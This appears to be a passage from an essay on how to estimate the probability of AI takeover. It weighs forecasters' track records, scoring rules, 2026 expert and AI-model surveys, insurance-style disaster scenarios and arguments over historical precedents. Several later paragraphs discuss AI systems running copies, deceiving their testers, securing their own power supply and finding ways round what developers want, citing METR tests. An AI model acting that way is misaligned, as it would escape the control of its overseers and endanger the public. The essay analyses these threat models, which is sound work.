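People often trust a forecaster who has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a good track record may not justify trusting forecasts of very unlikely events. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and always states it. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, so if the true chance is one in a million, G overstates it by a factor of ten thousand. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure that F had the better score.

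Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster's mark for each event is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. F and G differ on only one event in a hundred, and even there G loses very little. If ε is the 1% floor, the gap between their average scores is roughly ε², or 0.0001. Luck gives the individual scores a variance of about 0.1. With N forecasts each, luck will hide the gap unless

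√(0.1/N) is much smaller than ε².

N must therefore be on the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, which squares the errors, it must be about a trillion.

The figure of a hundred million forecasts depends on F and G forecasting different events, as Narayanan and Kapoor assume. If both forecast the same events, luck would affect them almost equally, and about a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough. If every event also had a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. Organisers could collect that many over time, so the error is easier to detect than the original figure suggests. But the 2022 tournament had only 172 questions, and a forecaster who predicts rare floods well may still be bad at predicting AI takeover.

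The first results from the tournament support this caution. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and accuracy was almost unrelated to how much long-term danger people expected. We therefore can't use their records to choose between 3% and 0.38%.

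Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. These underestimates are some reason to expect highly capable systems sooner than the superforecasters did, but they don't show how likely such systems would be to succeed in taking over.

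### Recent forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from a May and June 2026 survey about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall figures and introduces a dashboard on which a group of AI models makes similar forecasts. The columnist Harford reports the models' results in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026).

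| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Median expert, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Median expert, overall | 0.3% | 2% | – |
| AI models | under 0.5% | under 5% | – |

We can't compare these directly with the tournament's 3% and 0.38%, which were for extinction. They aren't forecasts of takeover, either. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey that comes closer, because it asked researchers about "extinction or extreme disempowerment". The median answer was 10%, but a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more.

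Definitions affect the figures at least as much as the choice of forecasters. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a panel of 272 experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, though a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe.

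The AI models' forecasts face the same difficulty, though they may seem more objective. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, and that researchers still need to learn how far this skill extends to other kinds. Harford sees an advantage in also asking the models about smaller disasters, because people can check those forecasts and might learn something about the larger risks. Such checks would fairly test the models' judgement about accidents but reveal less about their judgement of a takeover attempt.

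### Deciding without a reliable number

Defenders of forecasting reply that people make claims about the future anyway, and that numbers are better than vague words. A minister who hears that a risk is "negligible" can't tell whether the speaker means one in a thousand or one in a billion. A number also lets others ask what would change it. If two people both say they would worry more after an AI agent caused a national blackout, it helps to know that one already expects this to happen and the other thinks it almost impossible.

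Numerical forecasts can be useful even when no reference class fits well. In December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They raised this to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators still said Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good example of what forecasts can do, but it is a single success chosen by a supporter of forecasting. The forecasters also had news of troop movements and knew of many earlier invasions, whereas forecasters of AI takeover have much less evidence.

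A government that declines to estimate the chance of catastrophe must still decide whether to adopt safety measures. Suppose a measure is worth its cost only if that chance is above 1%. It would be worth adopting if the AI experts' estimate of 3% is right, but not if the superforecasters' 0.38% is. If the measure were cheap enough to be worthwhile at 0.01%, both groups should want it, and the government could act without knowing which of them was right.

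Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies of this second kind, which would help across a range of possible risks, even if the risk were negligible. A reader of their essay asked whether the policies shouldn't also be good if the risk is high. The reader also pointed out that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, but this claim depends on comparing two probabilities that, by their own argument, nobody can estimate well. They reply to such complaints that anyone who wants to limit people's freedom has to justify it first. That is a reasonable principle for a government, but it doesn't make a low estimate more reliable than a high one.

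### Writing disasters and pricing them

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate risks that have no precedents, based on terrorism insurance. The American government's programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks, such as a radioactive bomb in the centre of Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday. The description includes the street corner and the wind direction, so each insurer can work out which of its customers would be affected.

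For AI, one team would write similarly detailed accounts of catastrophes, including their causes and what might have prevented them. A separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each one was and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process as they learned more. In the simplest model that Carpenter and colleagues discuss, disasters occur at random at a steady rate. If the rate is r per year and the average loss is L, the expected loss over t years is r × t × L. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year and a loss of £20 billion would have an expected loss of £200 million a year.

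Keeping the teams separate is sensible because people who have spent weeks adding convincing details to a story are badly placed to judge how probable it is. The underwriters can also temper alarm, since they may examine a frightening story closely and give it a very low probability. Each new story adds to the possible disasters people have imagined, though nobody can tell how many remain unimagined.

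The Atlanta exercise is a precedent for only half of the proposal, however, because insurers estimate what the bomb would cost and not how likely it is. Underwriters would find the likelihood of an AI takeover as hard to estimate as other forecasters do. A car insurer who sets premiums too low soon loses money and corrects them, but an insurer who underestimated the chance of takeover would get no such feedback. The proposal seems more promising for events short of takeover, such as an AI system disabling a bank for a week, because underwriters have some experience of similar losses and would find out whether their estimates were accurate.

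### "But AI is different"

When sceptics offer a reassuring base rate, people who fear a takeover often answer that AI is different. *But AI is Different*, an anonymous 2026 essay, complains that this answer can dispose of any precedent. It gives three examples:

- People have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, so they can control AI systems. The answer is that a superintelligence would be more powerful and less like a human.
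- Humans and chimpanzees do not single-mindedly pursue one goal, so AI systems may not either. The answer is that a sufficiently intelligent system would find ways to do so.
- The supply of computing power limits how fast AI can improve itself. The answer is that a system cleverer than people would find a way round limits that they think are fixed.

In each case, the reply describes a future system so capable that the comparison no longer applies to it. Nobody can examine that system, so no evidence can count against the reply. *But AI is Different* argues that this is why well-informed people can look at the same facts and give probabilities as far apart as 1% and 50%. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a similar criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares.

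*But AI is Different* also claims that arguments of this type have a poor record, but it does not tally their successes and failures. Its main evidence is the example of Russian revolutionaries, who argued fiercely about the working class and the laws of history but missed what now seems most important for economic growth. It adds that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, so predictions about an unprecedented machine should be even less reliable. These are good reasons to be modest, but a commenter that described itself as an AI agent pointed out that they apply equally to anyone confident that AI belongs in a familiar class. Another reader argued that a clear mechanism can outweigh a precedent. Electricity and television did not replace all human thinking, but nobody had a plausible account of how they could.

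Accepting every claimed difference between the precedents and the new case would be as unreasonable as rejecting them all. A difference defeats a precedent if the outcome in the past cases depended on the feature that differs and there is evidence that the new case differs in that way. Without that evidence, the precedent still counts for something. When a precedent fails, the argument loses that support, but the failure is not evidence for the opposite conclusion.

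The coerced populations do not provide a reassuring base rate under this rule. Their rulers usually had more weapons and could watch and punish them. An AI system has no family to threaten, and it can run as many copies. The ability to run copies is a fact about software, not a guess about superintelligence. Other differences make AI easier to control, since developers can test a system in private and restore an earlier version. Human rulers did not always keep control either, since enslaved people in Haiti overthrew theirs.

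The precedent about computing power holds up better. A more capable system might find a way around the limit, but someone has to show that this is starting to happen, for instance by measuring how much AI research speeds up when the supply of computing power stays the same. Until then, people who expect a takeover are only assuming that such a system would get around the limit. The example about single-minded goals mainly concerns whether an AI system would try to take over, so it has little bearing on whether one would succeed.

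The same rule applies to alarming precedents. People build AI systems, test them before release and own the power stations that supply them, whereas the megafauna had no such control over the humans who hunted them. Mammoths with comparable advantages would have had much better prospects, so nobody can simply apply the 50% extinction rate to humanity. Someone who expects a takeover might answer that a sufficiently capable system would deceive its testers and secure its own electricity. That answer defends the precedent with the same kind of argument that *But AI is Different* objects to, and it needs the same kind of evidence.

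No past technology has ever taken over, so sceptics can also cite a base rate of zero. That base rate comes from technologies that could not look for ways round what people wanted, whereas METR's tests show that AI models can. A sceptic who rejects the mammoth precedent because AI is different, but still relies on this base rate, is being inconsistent.
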